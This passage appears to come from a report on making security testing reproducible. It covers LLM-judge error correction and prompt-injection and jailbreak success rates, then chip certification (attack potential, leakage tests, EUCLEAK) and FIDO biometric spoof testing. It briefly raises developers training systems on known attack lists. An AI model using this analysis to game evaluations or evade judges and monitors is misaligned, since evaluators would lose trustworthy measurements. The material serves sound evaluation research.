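Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with two systems that each have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly, but the laboratory reports 46% for system A and 60% for system B because the judge makes different mistakes on each. A judge with a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on A's replies, and 90% and 30% on B's, would produce these figures. Reporting only the judge's overall accuracy would hide this difference.

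If the laboratory knows both error rates, it can solve the equation for a:

a = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For A, this is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5, and for B it is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to language models that act as judges. Its method estimates the two error rates from a sample of replies that people have also labelled, and includes that sample's uncertainty in the margin of error. Suppose a laboratory judged 1,000 replies from system B and people labelled 200 more, half of them harmful. The uncorrected 60% would seem to have a margin of 3 points either way, but under this method the corrected 50% has a margin of about 10.

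A certifier can also apply the correction to the pass mark instead of the result, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes. If the pass mark is a true rate of 10%, the equivalent reported rate is 22% for system A and 36% for system B. A single pass mark for reported rates would be stricter for one product than for the other, and the developer could not tell by how much.

Correcting for judge errors works worst on systems where attacks rarely succeed. If a chatbot's true rate is 1% and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the laboratory should expect to report nearly 6%, and more than four in five of the flagged replies would be harmless. To correct this, the laboratory would need to know the FPR to within about half a point, which would take human labels on some 7,300 harmless replies. Having a person read the 60 or so replies in every thousand that the judge flags would take far less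 work and remove the false alarms, but it wouldn't recover harmful replies that the judge missed.

Judges' errors also depend on the attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 replies that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and human labelers agreed with the judge on only 1,437 (22%). Other widely used judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these replies, and their accuracy varied with both the model and the attack. These replies were unusually hard to judge because one judge had already flagged them all, so the same judges would do better on ordinary replies. But the errors changed the ranking of attacks. On one model, the method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction for false alarms.

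That method makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so the judge has many chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, it will flag at least one of 392 harmless replies 98% of the time. Counting a request as a successful attack when any one attempt is flagged can therefore produce a high success rate against a system that never gave a harmful reply.

Switching judges can reverse a comparison between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

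Human labels are not a perfect reference either. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when people mislabel replies, the judge's measured error rates reflect its agreement with those people rather than its accuracy. Labels also depend on the definition of harm. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. A laboratory that counts only usable instructions would report a lower attack success rate from the same replies.

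### Settings that nobody reports

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) varied settings that papers on jailbreaks often leave out. One is temperature, which controls how randomly a model answers, including the automatic judge that decides whether an attack succeeded. When a success required ten harmful verdicts in a row, one attack's success rate was 86% with the judge's temperature at 0 and 32% with it at 1. Across their experiments, requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. The test used only ten requests and fairly small open models, so the exact figures are unreliable. The attack methods generally kept the same order, which suggests that rankings may hold even when differences in settings make the rates useless for a pass mark.

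The rest of the product matters at least as much. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, 200 prompt-injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. Safeguards around the model reduced the 78.6% to 57.1%. A report could give any of these numbers as the attack success rate of Opus 4.6.

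A developer can also change a product's safety without changing the model. Anthropic says it largely dealt with some safety issues in its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models by updating claude.ai's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. A laboratory that accessed the same model another way, without that prompt, would be testing a product that lacked the fix.

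Developers do not publish comparable figures either. VentureBeat compared documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic reported prompt-injection results for four kinds of use, several with multiple attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for one kind of use, Meta relied on a public set of 97 tasks, and Google published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

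### What a test method has to fix

These failures determine what a written method must specify before two laboratories can expect to measure the same thing. For the invented chatbot, the method might include the following entries.

| Item | Entry in the method |
|---|---|
| System version and settings | Model version and date, system prompt, filters switched on, temperature, maximum length of reply, tools the chatbot can use |
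| Goals | 200 requests drawn from a written policy; for each, two people confirm that complying would break the policy |
| Attempts and budget | 50 attempts per goal, at most ten messages each, each attempt started afresh; attacker has only a normal user account |
| Combining rule | A goal counts as achieved if any of the 50 attempts works; the laboratory also reports the share of single attempts that work |
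| Judge | Named model and version at temperature 0, with written success criteria; a person reads every flagged reply; the laboratory measures TPR and FPR on this chatbot's replies |

The laboratory should also keep the result of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues found that comparisons often cannot be repaired afterwards without such records, and they had to run new experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough. With full records, a certifier could recalculate a result under a different combining rule, or have another judge reread the replies.

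Two laboratories can choose different attacks even when all five items are fixed, but fixing the attacks as well would let developers train on them. Chouldechova and colleagues cite such training as a case where repeating the exact procedure is not enough for a valid comparison. A valid comparison also does not always require an identical procedure. A laboratory assessing toxic speech in Canada would need different prompts in English and French, but the same definition of toxic speech for both.

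Chouldechova and colleagues criticize turning red-teaming results into numbers and comparing them. They exempt red-teaming that is meant to discover weaknesses.

Kaur disputes some people's conclusion that safety tests are close to worthless. If 520 independent prompts produce no harmful replies, the true rate for prompts of that kind is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. That bound is useful for common harms but far too weak for rare and catastrophic ones.

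Kaur argues that the success rate is the wrong thing to report for attacks by skilled people. A red team that would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones is nine times as likely to fail against a safe chatbot as against an unsafe one. A team that would break 90% of unsafe systems but 85% of safe ones is only one and a half times as likely to. To tell the teams apart, a certifier could have each attack a reference system with a known weakness and an acceptable one. The acceptable one is harder to supply, because someone first has to establish that it is safe.

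## Chips tested with a points scale and with a fixed leakage test

Bank cards, passports and security keys for logging in to websites all contain a chip that holds a secret cryptographic key. The chip signs messages with the key and should never reveal it, even to a thief with the device and a well-equipped workshop. The industry tests these chips in two ways. Under Common Criteria, skilled people attack the chip and score the effort their easiest successful attack takes. Under ISO/IEC 17825, a laboratory measures the chip while it works and applies a fixed statistical test to the measurements.

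Chip security researcher Sylvain Guilley (2015) wrote on a slide that a test is reproducible, whereas an evaluation leaves room to innovate but depends on the evaluator's skill. AI red-teaming involves the same choice, between a list of 100 attack prompts and the instruction "try hard to break it", but the chip industry has years of experience with both approaches.

### Common Criteria and attack potential

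Common Criteria is an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products. ISO and IEC publish it as ISO/IEC 15408 and the accompanying manual for evaluators as ISO/IEC 18045. An accredited, independent laboratory examines the product. A certification body, which in Europe is often a government agency, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

The vulnerability assessment, the part of the evaluation that resembles red-teaming, has five levels, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), a draft European standard for tamper-resistant chips, links AVA_VAN.4 to attackers with moderate attack potential and AVA_VAN.5 to those with high attack potential.

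Attack potential is a points score for the effort an attack needs, an idea that some AI testers have taken up as the cost of breaking a model. For chips, the points come from ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), guidance from the European Union's cybersecurity agency. It has six factors:

| Factor | Lowest rating | Highest rating with points | Points for finding the attack | Points for exploiting it |
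|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour | Over four months | 0 to 6 | 0 to 10 |
| Expertise | Layman | Experts in several fields | 0 to 7 | 0 to 6 |
| Knowledge of the chip | Public | Design secrets open to a few of the developer's staff | 0 to 9 | 0 to 5 |
| Access to samples | Fewer than 10 chips | More than 100 chips | 0 to 3 | 0 to 6 |
| Equipment | None | Several kinds of bespoke equipment | 0 to 7 | 0 to 8 |
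| Special samples | Not needed | Samples that never leave the developer | 0 to 9 | Not allowed |

Most of the ratings have definitions that a laboratory can check. Equipment is standard if it costs up to €10,000 to buy, specialised up to €200,000, and bespoke above that. A proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and adjust its settings, while an expert can devise a new attack or adapt a complex one. The number of samples matters because many attacks destroy chips or work only on some of them.

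Special samples are versions of the chip with some protections switched off, or with a key the laboratory already knows. They save a laboratory weeks of work, but an attacker may not be able to get them. The evaluator therefore scores the attack twice, once as performed with the samples and once as an attacker would have to perform it without them. In most cases the lower score counts.

The split between finding and exploiting an attack is specific to smartcards. Finding it includes proving that it works and ends with a script, a step-by-step description. Exploiting it means a different attacker follows the script on another copy of the chip. According to ENISA, the two are split because users of a certificate need to know how difficult an attack is once someone has published the script online. The final score adds the two parts together.

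### A worked rating

Suppose a laboratory finds that it can make a bank card's chip reveal its key by disturbing the chip with a laser. These invented ratings use ENISA's points:

| Factor | Finding the attack | Points | Exploiting it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over a month | 5 | Under a week | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge of the chip | Sensitive design information | 4 | Nothing beyond the script | 0 |
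| Access to samples | 10 to 29 chips | 1 | 10 to 29 chips | 2 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Special samples | Not needed | 0 | Not allowed | |
| Total | | 18 | | 12 |

The score is 30. A chip gets no rating if its easiest attack scores below 16 points. A score of 16 to 20 means the chip resists attackers with basic attack potential, 21 to 24 means enhanced-basic, 25 to 30 means moderate, and 31 or more means high. This chip could therefore pass at AVA_VAN.4 but would miss AVA_VAN.5 by one point.

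A second laboratory might judge that only an expert could follow the script. Expertise for exploiting would then score 4 instead of 2, the total would be 32, and the chip would pass at the highest level. Raising any one of the eleven ratings by a single step would also be enough for the chip to pass at that level. Two laboratories can therefore agree on what the attack is and how it works and still reach opposite verdicts.

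Many of the ratings are also estimates. ENISA thinks an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a chip, so the evaluator rates the time the attack would take, not the time spent on it. Laboratories often estimate the exploitation part without carrying it out in full. ENISA requires a laboratory that claims an attack would take more than four months to support the figure with measurements or analysis, not intuition or a lucky success. Ratings must also reflect how hard the attack would be for an outsider, even if the laboratory already has a procedure from an earlier job.

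Some attacks get the top rating because they would be useless in practice. ENISA's example is a card with its own key, in a system that blocks lost cards within days. An attacker who takes a week to extract that key gains nothing. If the whole system shares the key, an attack could be worthwhile even if it took a year. The score therefore depends on the threat model, and a laboratory can't rate a chip without knowing how people will use it.

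The evaluator has to justify each rating in the report, and the developer can challenge it before certification. If they cannot agree, the certification body decides. This makes the final ratings more consistent than the evaluators' first estimates, though the developer will mostly argue for ratings that favor its chip.

However, the scale only helps laboratories agree on how to score attacks they have found. A laboratory that overlooks the easiest attack will report the higher score of the next easiest, an error that always favours the manufacturer. A points scale would still have helped the certifier whose two red teams found 3 and 31 ways to break a chatbot, because the certifier could have compared each team's easiest attack instead of the counts.

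### How the attack list stays current

ENISA's guidance also lists and briefly describes kinds of attack. They include physical tampering, disturbing the chip so that it makes errors, attacks on its random number generator, software attacks, and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from a chip's power use, radiation or timing. The laboratory must consider every listed kind for each chip, but it chooses which to carry out, with the certification body's agreement. ENISA says the list is not exhaustive and encourages laboratories to look for new attacks.

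According to Alain Merle's *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards*, the group that maintains the list began as an informal gathering of chip makers, card makers, software developers, laboratories, certification bodies and service providers. They wanted a common understanding of the rules and comparable results. The Joint Interpretation Library, through which European certification bodies agree on how to read Common Criteria, later took over management of the group.

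The group also produces example ratings, so that laboratories can compare a new attack with one that has an agreed score. Thomas Schröder's *Examples for the Calculation of Attack Potential for Smartcards* says the examples use theoretical chip designs with publicly known protections, which avoids exposing any manufacturer's product. Evaluators may use the examples, but they still have to demonstrate that an attack applies to the chip they are testing. The public guidance only outlines each attack, and laboratories have to ask the certification bodies for detailed descriptions and reference ratings.

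This arrangement lets the group update the test without reopening the ISO standard. The CCDB, the board that develops Common Criteria, published version 2.9 of the group's guidance as *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2013). The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) is version 3.2.1. The points table in the guidance replaces the one in the general evaluation manual, and the European edition applies to every version of Common Criteria.

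An attack's score can also fall over time. When a laboratory invents a technique, the time and expertise that went into inventing it count towards the score until a date that the certification body sets and the scheme harmonises. ENISA also expects to revise the equipment ratings as tools become cheaper. If an attack's equipment moves from bespoke to specialised, its score falls by 4 points, for example from 34 to 30. A chip that passed at AVA_VAN.5 would then fail if a laboratory tested it again, even though the chip had not changed, so the certificate records resistance at a certain date.

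A detailed public list would also help criminals, but secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the reference ratings are reasonable. The manufacturers who help set those ratings benefit when an attack is rated as difficult. The main safeguard against this is that certification bodies also belong to the group.

### The European scheme and its laboratories

The EU has adopted this system in its own certification scheme, the EUCC, set up by a 2024 regulation. ENISA's guidance is a version of the expert group's document. A new version becomes binding after a committee of national authorities endorses it and the European Commission adds it to the regulation, which slows updates. Version 2, which mostly made clarifications, dates from February 2025. The committee endorsed it in March, but ENISA dates the final version 16 December 2025. A new kind of attack that had to go through the same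 procedure could therefore wait most of a year. The detailed descriptions that certification bodies hold are not in the regulation, so the expert group can presumably update them faster.

A laboratory needs accreditation to work under the scheme. For certificates at "high", the EU's highest assurance level, it also needs authorisation from the national cybersecurity authority. ENISA says the authorisation covers a laboratory's competence and its ability to protect confidential information, which matters because manufacturers hand over design secrets and source code. Peers from other countries also assess the certification bodies that issue certificates at this level.

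Much of the supervision takes place during each evaluation. ENISA expects testing of a new chip at AVA_VAN.5 to take about three person-months, and testing of a product built on a certified chip to take one to three. A laboratory that departs from these figures must explain why to the certification body. The certification body also helps decide which attacks the laboratory tries and whether it may use special samples.

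ENISA's guidance does not provide for a trial in which several laboratories attack the same chip without seeing each other's results. The scheme uses common ratings, discussion and review to promote agreement. That may work well, but it doesn't give buyers a reproducibility figure they could use.

### The leakage test

A chip's power use and radiation vary slightly with the data it is processing, and a side-channel attack uses these variations to work out the key. The leakage test checks only whether such variations exist, so the laboratory doesn't have to recover a key.

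The idea comes from *A testing methodology for side channel resistance validation* (2015), a proposal published by the chip security company Rambus. It called for results that laboratories could reproduce without excessive testing time or exceptional operators, and acknowledged that no standardised programme can guarantee resistance to all attacks. ISO and IEC adopted a version of the test in ISO/IEC 17825, first published in 2016. ISO (2024) describes the current edition as the test for security levels 3 and 4 of ISO/IEC 19790, the two highest levels in the international standard for cryptographic modules. The United States and Canada build on that standard in FIPS 140-3, which governs the cryptographic products their governments buy.

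In a common form of the test, the laboratory records the chip's power use many times while it processes one fixed input, and many times while it processes random inputs. If the chip leaks nothing, the two groups of recordings should have the same average at every moment. The laboratory compares them with Welch's t-test:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is a group's average at one moment, s is its standard deviation and n is the number of recordings in the group. A chip customarily fails if t is above 4.5 or below −4.5. Suppose each group has 5,000 recordings, the averages are 10.0 and 10.1 units, and both standard deviations are 1. Then t is 0.1 / √(2/5,000), or 5, and the chip fails.

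If there is no leak, t exceeds 4.5 at a given moment only about 7 times in a million. This fits the 99.999% confidence level that *Avoiding Falsely Passing a Device in TVLA Testing* (Gilbert Goodwill, 2017) gives as an example. TVLA, short for "test vector leakage assessment", is the usual name for this kind of test.

This leaves little to argue about compared with an attack by experts, because the laboratory doesn't decide which attacks to try, how long to persist or how difficult an attack was. A supplier's summary of the ISO (2024) standard calls the approach "push-button" and describes its cost as moderate.

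### False alarms and missed leaks

The most thorough published criticism is *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, in which Carolyn Whitnall and Oswald examined the 2016 edition. That edition relied on the leakage test alone to decide whether a chip was vulnerable to the main family of side-channel attacks, which raised the hope that any device that passed would be secure against the simpler attacks in that family. Whitnall and Oswald found "a number of grave issues" in the standard and in how it had adapted the original test. In a companion paper, *A Cautionary Note Regarding the Usage of Leakage Detection Tests* (2019), they add that such tests in general can produce false positives, that a pass is hard to interpret, and that they cannot cover every eventuality.

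False positives arise because the laboratory tests each of the many moments in a recording. With 100,000 independent moments and a threshold of 4.5, a chip with no leak would have about a 50% chance of exceeding the threshold somewhere. Neighbouring moments resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower. The laboratory can repeat the test on new recordings and count only the moments that fail both times, but that doubles the work.

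The test can also detect a real difference that is harmless. Markku-Juhani Saarinen, a cryptographer who has worked on applying the standard to newer encryption methods, points out that some of these methods' private keys contain parts that anyone can derive from public information. The test reports these parts as leaking even though they are not secret. An evaluator therefore has to decide before the test begins which data count as secret, much as a red team has to decide which replies count as harmful.

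A pass is harder to interpret than a failure, because a real leak will stay below the threshold if the laboratory makes too few recordings. The size of a leak is usually given as d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. With N recordings split equally between the groups, t should be about d × √N / 2. A leak with a d of 0.04 would give a t of about 2 after 10,000 recordings, and the test would detect it less than 1% of the time. An attacker who can make a million recordings could easily detect the same leak.

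The test also compares only averages at single moments, so it does not detect leaks that attackers exploit by combining several measurements. ENISA warns that chips with a common protection against simple side-channel attacks can still be vulnerable to such attacks.

### What the revision changed

ISO published a second edition of the standard in January 2024. In the newer versions, as Saarinen describes them, the security level sets the smallest leak that the test has to detect, which is a d of 0.04 at level 3 and 0.01 at level 4. This size and the acceptable rates of false positives and missed leaks determine the number of recordings and the threshold. The Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to allow for the number of moments tested.

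As an example, take 100,000 moments, a 5% chance that a leak-free chip fails anywhere, and a 5% chance of missing a leak of the specified size. The correction divides the first 5% by 100,000, which raises the threshold from 4.5 to about 5.0. The number of recordings is

N = 4 × (C + 1.645)² / d²

where C is the threshold and 1.645 corresponds to the 5% chance of a miss. This comes to about 110,000 recordings at level 3 and 1.8 million at level 4. A pass now has a definite meaning, because the laboratory can name the size of leak it would probably have found. Few AI red teams can say as much about the attacks that failed.

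Under the revision, the laboratory still influences the result, because a poorly placed probe records more noise, which makes d smaller. Goodwill notes that the test requires an evaluator to find the signal, which may be a new skill for a laboratory. He recommends that vendors supply circuit diagrams, places to connect instruments, and a trigger signal that marks when the relevant operation begins.

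Suppose a chip's leak has a d of 0.04 in a good laboratory and 0.02 in one whose recordings are twice as noisy. Both laboratories follow the level 3 procedure above, with the same threshold and number of recordings. The good laboratory would fail the chip about 95% of the time, and the other about 5% of the time. Even with the statistics fixed, differences in recording quality can change the result, and as with the points scale, the less skilled laboratory is more likely to pass the chip.

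### EUCLEAK

In *EUCLEAK*, Thomas Roche (2024) of the French security company NinjaLab showed that an attacker could extract the secret key from a YubiKey 5, a widely used security key, and so copy the device. He traced the side-channel weakness to a software library from Infineon, which makes the chip inside. Exploiting it requires a few minutes with the opened device, specialist skills and equipment that costs at least about €10,000. Roche advises people to keep using their keys, because logging in without one is riskier.

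He estimates that the weakness had existed for more than 14 years and had gone through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations and just under 30 updates to existing certificates. His own counts roughly match these estimates. His appendix lists 83 certificates from 2010 to 2024, while his chart of chip families adds up to 77. Both give 27 updates.

About a third of the evaluations were one level below the top, although his abstract describes them all as "highest-level". His introduction gives the level as AVA_VAN.4 for TPMs, the security chips in computers, and AVA_VAN.5 for the others, and his appendix lists 28 of the 83 certificates as being for TPMs. The count is also correct only if every version of the library had the weakness. Roche demonstrated the full attack on two products and found strong evidence of the weakness in two more. He suspects the rest have it too, which Infineon neither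 clearly confirmed nor denied.

These were not 80 independent attempts to break the library. Roche's chart shows only 19 chip models, and one entry in his appendix has seven certificates. Evaluators are also meant to build on each other's work. Under ENISA's guidance, a laboratory that tests a product built on a certified chip takes the chip's properties from the earlier evaluation and may not use its own test software to repeat that evaluation. This saves a lot of money, but later laboratories are likely to miss anything the first one missed.

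The points scale does not seem to be at fault. Applying ENISA's table to Roche's account gives a rough rating, with a low and a high estimate wherever the entry is debatable:

| Factor | Finding it, low | Finding it, high | Exploiting it, low | Exploiting it, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Expertise | 5 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Knowledge of the chip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Access to samples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
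| Equipment | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Special samples | 0 | 2 | | |
| Total | 13 | 18 | 9 | 12 |

The high estimate allows for more than four months of work, experts in two fields, and points for a similar, openly sold card that Roche used to study the library. The low and high estimates total 22 and 30 points, both below the 31 that AVA_VAN.5 requires. A certification body might rate some entries differently, but a laboratory that had found this attack would probably have had to fail the chip. It is more likely that the chip passed because no laboratory found the attack.

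Roche's timeline suggests why. He noticed early in 2022 that one step of the calculation took a varying amount of time. His first attack, in 2023, failed, and he closed the project that summer. He reopened it in early 2024 and succeeded in March. A laboratory with about three person-months for the whole chip would have had good reason to give up on this step and move on to the rest of the list. However, laboratories can read the source code, which gives them an advantage over him.

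Evaluations had missed weaknesses before this one. Roche cites two in evaluated products, ROCA and TPM-Fail, which independent researchers discovered. In 2021, his own company reported another in an older family of chips from a different manufacturer, NXP.

The leakage test might not have done better. The chip leaked a random number that it generates for each signature, rather than the key itself, and it disguised that number with a second random number before the step that leaked. A laboratory that compared signatures made with a fixed key or message against signatures made with random ones would have had fresh random numbers in both groups, so the average recordings would have been about the same and the chip would probably have passed. Detecting the leak would have required sorting the recordings by the disguised number, which only someone with access to the chip's inner workings could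 do.

A much simpler check could have revealed a possible weakness. Engineers commonly require calculations on secrets to take the same amount of time whatever the secret is, and Roche was surprised that this one did not. He adds that varying time does not always make an attack possible. But constant time is easy to verify, and two laboratories would rarely disagree about whether a chip meets the requirement.

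Roche's publication let others check the finding. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security company NCC Group, on request, set out to reproduce it in late 2024. A laboratory that had tested the chip for years without finding the weakness could now look for it in every product with the same library.

The certificates took longer to update. Roche informed Infineon and the French and German certification bodies in April 2024, and by July Infineon had a working fix. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security then issued three new certificates for TPMs with updated software and was still analysing other products with Infineon chips and libraries. The office also told heise online that German identity documents do not use the affected combination. In a talk in March 2025, Roche noted that Infineon had still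 made no public statement.

Most devices already in use can't receive the fix, because their owners have no way to update the library. Infineon offered Roche a corrected TPM to examine, but he declined because he could not easily have confirmed the change without the source code. He left that to the licensed laboratories, which can read the code.

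## Biometric sensors tested with fake fingerprints and faces

A phone that unlocks with a fingerprint may also unlock for a gelatin copy of the finger, and an app that checks a customer's face may accept a photograph or a mask. Testers call the use of such a fake a presentation attack, because the attacker presents it to the sensor. ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing resistance to these attacks. The current edition, published in January 2023, replaced one from 2017 (ISO/IEC, 2023).

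Biometric laboratories work somewhere between the two approaches used in chip evaluation, where evaluators either let experts attack freely or apply one fixed measurement. Their rules specify which kinds of fakes to test and how to count the results, but each laboratory makes its own fakes.

### Species and the worst result

In the standard, an attack instrument is the object that an attacker presents. A species is a set of instruments made by the same method that differ only in whose finger or face they copy, so it is effectively a test family. For example, gelatin casts of fifteen people's fingers made from one recipe are one species, and casts made from a second gelatin recipe are another.

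The standard has two basic error rates, one for attacks and one for genuine users:

APCER = attempts with one species that the detector takes for genuine / all attempts with that species

BPCER = genuine attempts that the detector takes for attacks / all genuine attempts

APCER stands for attack presentation classification error rate, and BPCER for bona fide presentation classification error rate. The laboratory calculates APCER separately for each species. For a given attack potential, the measure of effort also used in chip testing, it reports the highest APCER among the species at that level. It also needs BPCER, because a detector that rejected every finger would have an APCER of zero but lock out every owner.

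Both rates describe the detector alone. To fool a complete product, a fake also has to match the owner's stored fingerprint, so testers use the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR). This is the share of attempts with one species in which the whole system accepts the fake as the owner.

An average over species would hide a total failure. Suppose a sensor stops 13 of 14 species every time but always accepts wood glue. With 150 attempts per species, it accepts 150 fakes out of 2,100, or 7.1%. Even if two species always worked, the average would be 14.3%, which would pass under a 15% limit. But attackers who learn that wood glue works will use it, and they will succeed every time. A laboratory could also lower the average by adding species that are easy to detect, but this can never lower the worst result.

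### The FIDO programme

ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers methods and reporting, so a certification programme has to set its own pass mark. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops ways of logging in without passwords, runs one programme for the biometric parts of login devices and another for apps that compare a selfie with an identity document. Both use version 4.1 of the Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), which its *Face Verification Resource Documentation* lists as the active version.

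The laboratory recruits 15 people of varied age and gender and enrols them on the product. It then chooses 14 types of fake, called species. Six are Level A fakes, such as a printed photograph, which a layman could make in a day with ordinary equipment. Eight are Level B fakes, such as a paper mask or a silicone cast from a mould, which take some skill and up to a week to make. The test excludes Level C, which includes silicone masks and the more sophisticated deepfakes.

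For each species, the laboratory makes one fake per person, 210 in all. It checks that each fake is usable, for example by confirming that a similar sensor without spoof detection accepts it. Without this check, a badly made cast would count in the product's favour. A tester then presents each fake ten times, which gives 150 attempts per species and 2,100 in total.

For login devices, the lower levels of certification allow an IAPAR of up to 15% for each species, or 22 successes in 150 attempts. The higher levels allow 7%, or 10 successes. Selfie apps must meet the 7% limit for each species and a 4% limit over all 2,100 attempts. The overall limit excludes products that are mediocre against every species, since 10 successes on each would meet the 7% limit but total 140, which is more than the 84 allowed.

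The manufacturer sets the product's matching threshold, which must stay the same throughout testing. The product must also accept genuine users at that threshold. Depending on the level, 25 to 245 genuine users each make ten attempts, and the upper end of an 80% confidence interval for the false reject rate must be below 7% or 5%.

The attack limits have no such margin, so the laboratory just counts successful attacks. This makes verdicts near the limit unstable, and judging by the worst species makes them more so. Suppose a sensor's true attack success rate is 4% for every species and all attempts are independent. The sensor has a 96% chance of allowing no more than 10 successful attacks with any one species, but only a 57% chance of doing so with all 14. Two laboratories using identical procedures would reach opposite verdicts about half the time. At a true rate of 3%, the chance of passing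 rises to 92%. The FIDO Alliance expects manufacturers to aim well below the limits for this reason.

### How the rules have changed

| Version | People | Species (A + B) | Attempts per species | Limit for each species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | 10 | 6 + 4 | 50 | Under 20%, but one species per level may reach just under 50% |
| October 2020 | 25 | 6 + 6 | 250 | Under 7% |
| January 2025 | 15 | 6 + 8 | 150 | 15% or 7%, depending on the level |

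Under the 2019 *FIDO Biometrics Requirements*, a sensor could accept one kind of cast in 24 of 50 attempts and still earn a certificate. The 2020 *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* removed that allowance. In September 2021, FIDO introduced a lower certificate level with a 15% limit, reduced the number of people in the test and added two Level B species (kinds of fake). A sensor that accepts one species in 20 of 150 attempts (13%) would have failed under the 2020 rules but can now earn the lower level. Buyers comparing certificates therefore need to know the version and level as well as the name.

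FIDO can add a new kind of attack without changing the rest of the test. Its 2019 list of face attacks had no deepfakes. In August 2023 FIDO added deepfake videos to Levels A and B but kept the same number of species, formula and pass mark. A video that a cheap tool animates from a single photograph is now Level A. FIDO also expects to move attacks between levels as knowledge of them spreads.

### No successes in 150 attempts

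Suppose a laboratory tries one species 150 times and never succeeds. If the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 0.02

so at 95% confidence the true rate could still be about 2%. A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of attempts. The 250 attempts of the 2020 rules would have brought the limit down to 1.2%, and the 50 attempts of 2019 only to 5.8%.

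The attempts are not independent, because each person's fake is used ten times. The correction that Kaur applied to families of prompts also works here. If results for the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 150 attempts are equivalent to about 79 independent ones, and the limit rises to 3.7%. If all ten attempts with a given fake always ended the same way, the 150 attempts would be equivalent to only 15, and the limit would be 18%. A laboratory that wants a firmer result should therefore recruit more people before adding more attempts per person.

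An attacker usually gets several tries. FIDO has laboratories switch off the retry limit during the test, but in use, selfie apps may allow up to five transactions. With five independent tries, a true success rate of 2% per try gives the attacker a 10% chance of getting in. The chance rises to 30% at a rate of 7%, and would be 56% at 15% for a login device that allowed five tries.

Manufacturers may publish a rate of 0% without its upper limit. The Paypers' *iProov's Dynamic Liveness solution earns FIDO Certification* reports that a selfie product from iProov had an IAPAR of 0% after more than 10,000 tests. If these were all independent attacks with one species, the upper limit would be 0.03%. FIDO's rules guarantee only 150 attempts per species, which gives a limit of 2% for each. The result gives no limit for species that the laboratory did not make.

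### What the laboratory decides

FIDO describes kinds of attack in general terms, and the laboratory chooses the species. Half of the Level B species must suit the product's particular technology. Each make and model of printer counts as a separate species, and so does a photograph with holes cut for the eyes. For faces, FIDO's examples name only four kinds of Level A attack and three of Level B, so a laboratory has to fill many of its 14 places with variations. One laboratory might use six printers where another uses two printers, two phones and two deepfake tools. Anyone who sorts attacks into families, such as the benchmark consortium MLCommons with its taxonomy of jailbreaks, has to decide how different two attacks must be to count separately.

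FIDO's biometric secretariat, the staff who oversee the tests, must approve each selection. Laboratories also send it their recipes, and it must ensure that species are "relatively equivalent between Laboratories". FIDO does not define how similar they must be.

The result also depends on the laboratory's skill in making the fakes. Suppose a careful laboratory's gelatin casts get past a sensor 10% of the time and a less practised laboratory's casts 4% of the time. Under the 7% limit, the sensor would pass on that species 11% of the time at the first laboratory and 96% of the time at the second. The check on each fake removes useless casts, but both laboratories' casts could meet it. As with chips, the less skilled laboratory is more likely to issue a pass.

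The manufacturer also receives the recipes and materials well before the test, so it could tune its detector to them, much as a developer could train a chatbot on a known list of prompts. Making the fakes from new people's fingers and faces protects against this only partly, because the manufacturer still knows the materials. For software-only products, the laboratory takes sole control of a copy, and the manufacturer is not allowed to keep the test images.

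Even the written rules are inconsistent. FIDO requires that fewer than 4% of attacks on selfie apps succeed overall, but gives the maximum as 84 successes in 2,100, which is exactly 4%. A larger discrepancy concerns how often a login device may accept another person's real finger. For BioLevel 2, the limit is 1 in 100 in the summary table and 1 in 10,000 in the text. The table is probably right, because the 25 people required for that level give only 300 pairings, far too few to demonstrate a rate of 1 in 10,000.

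### How laboratories gain approval

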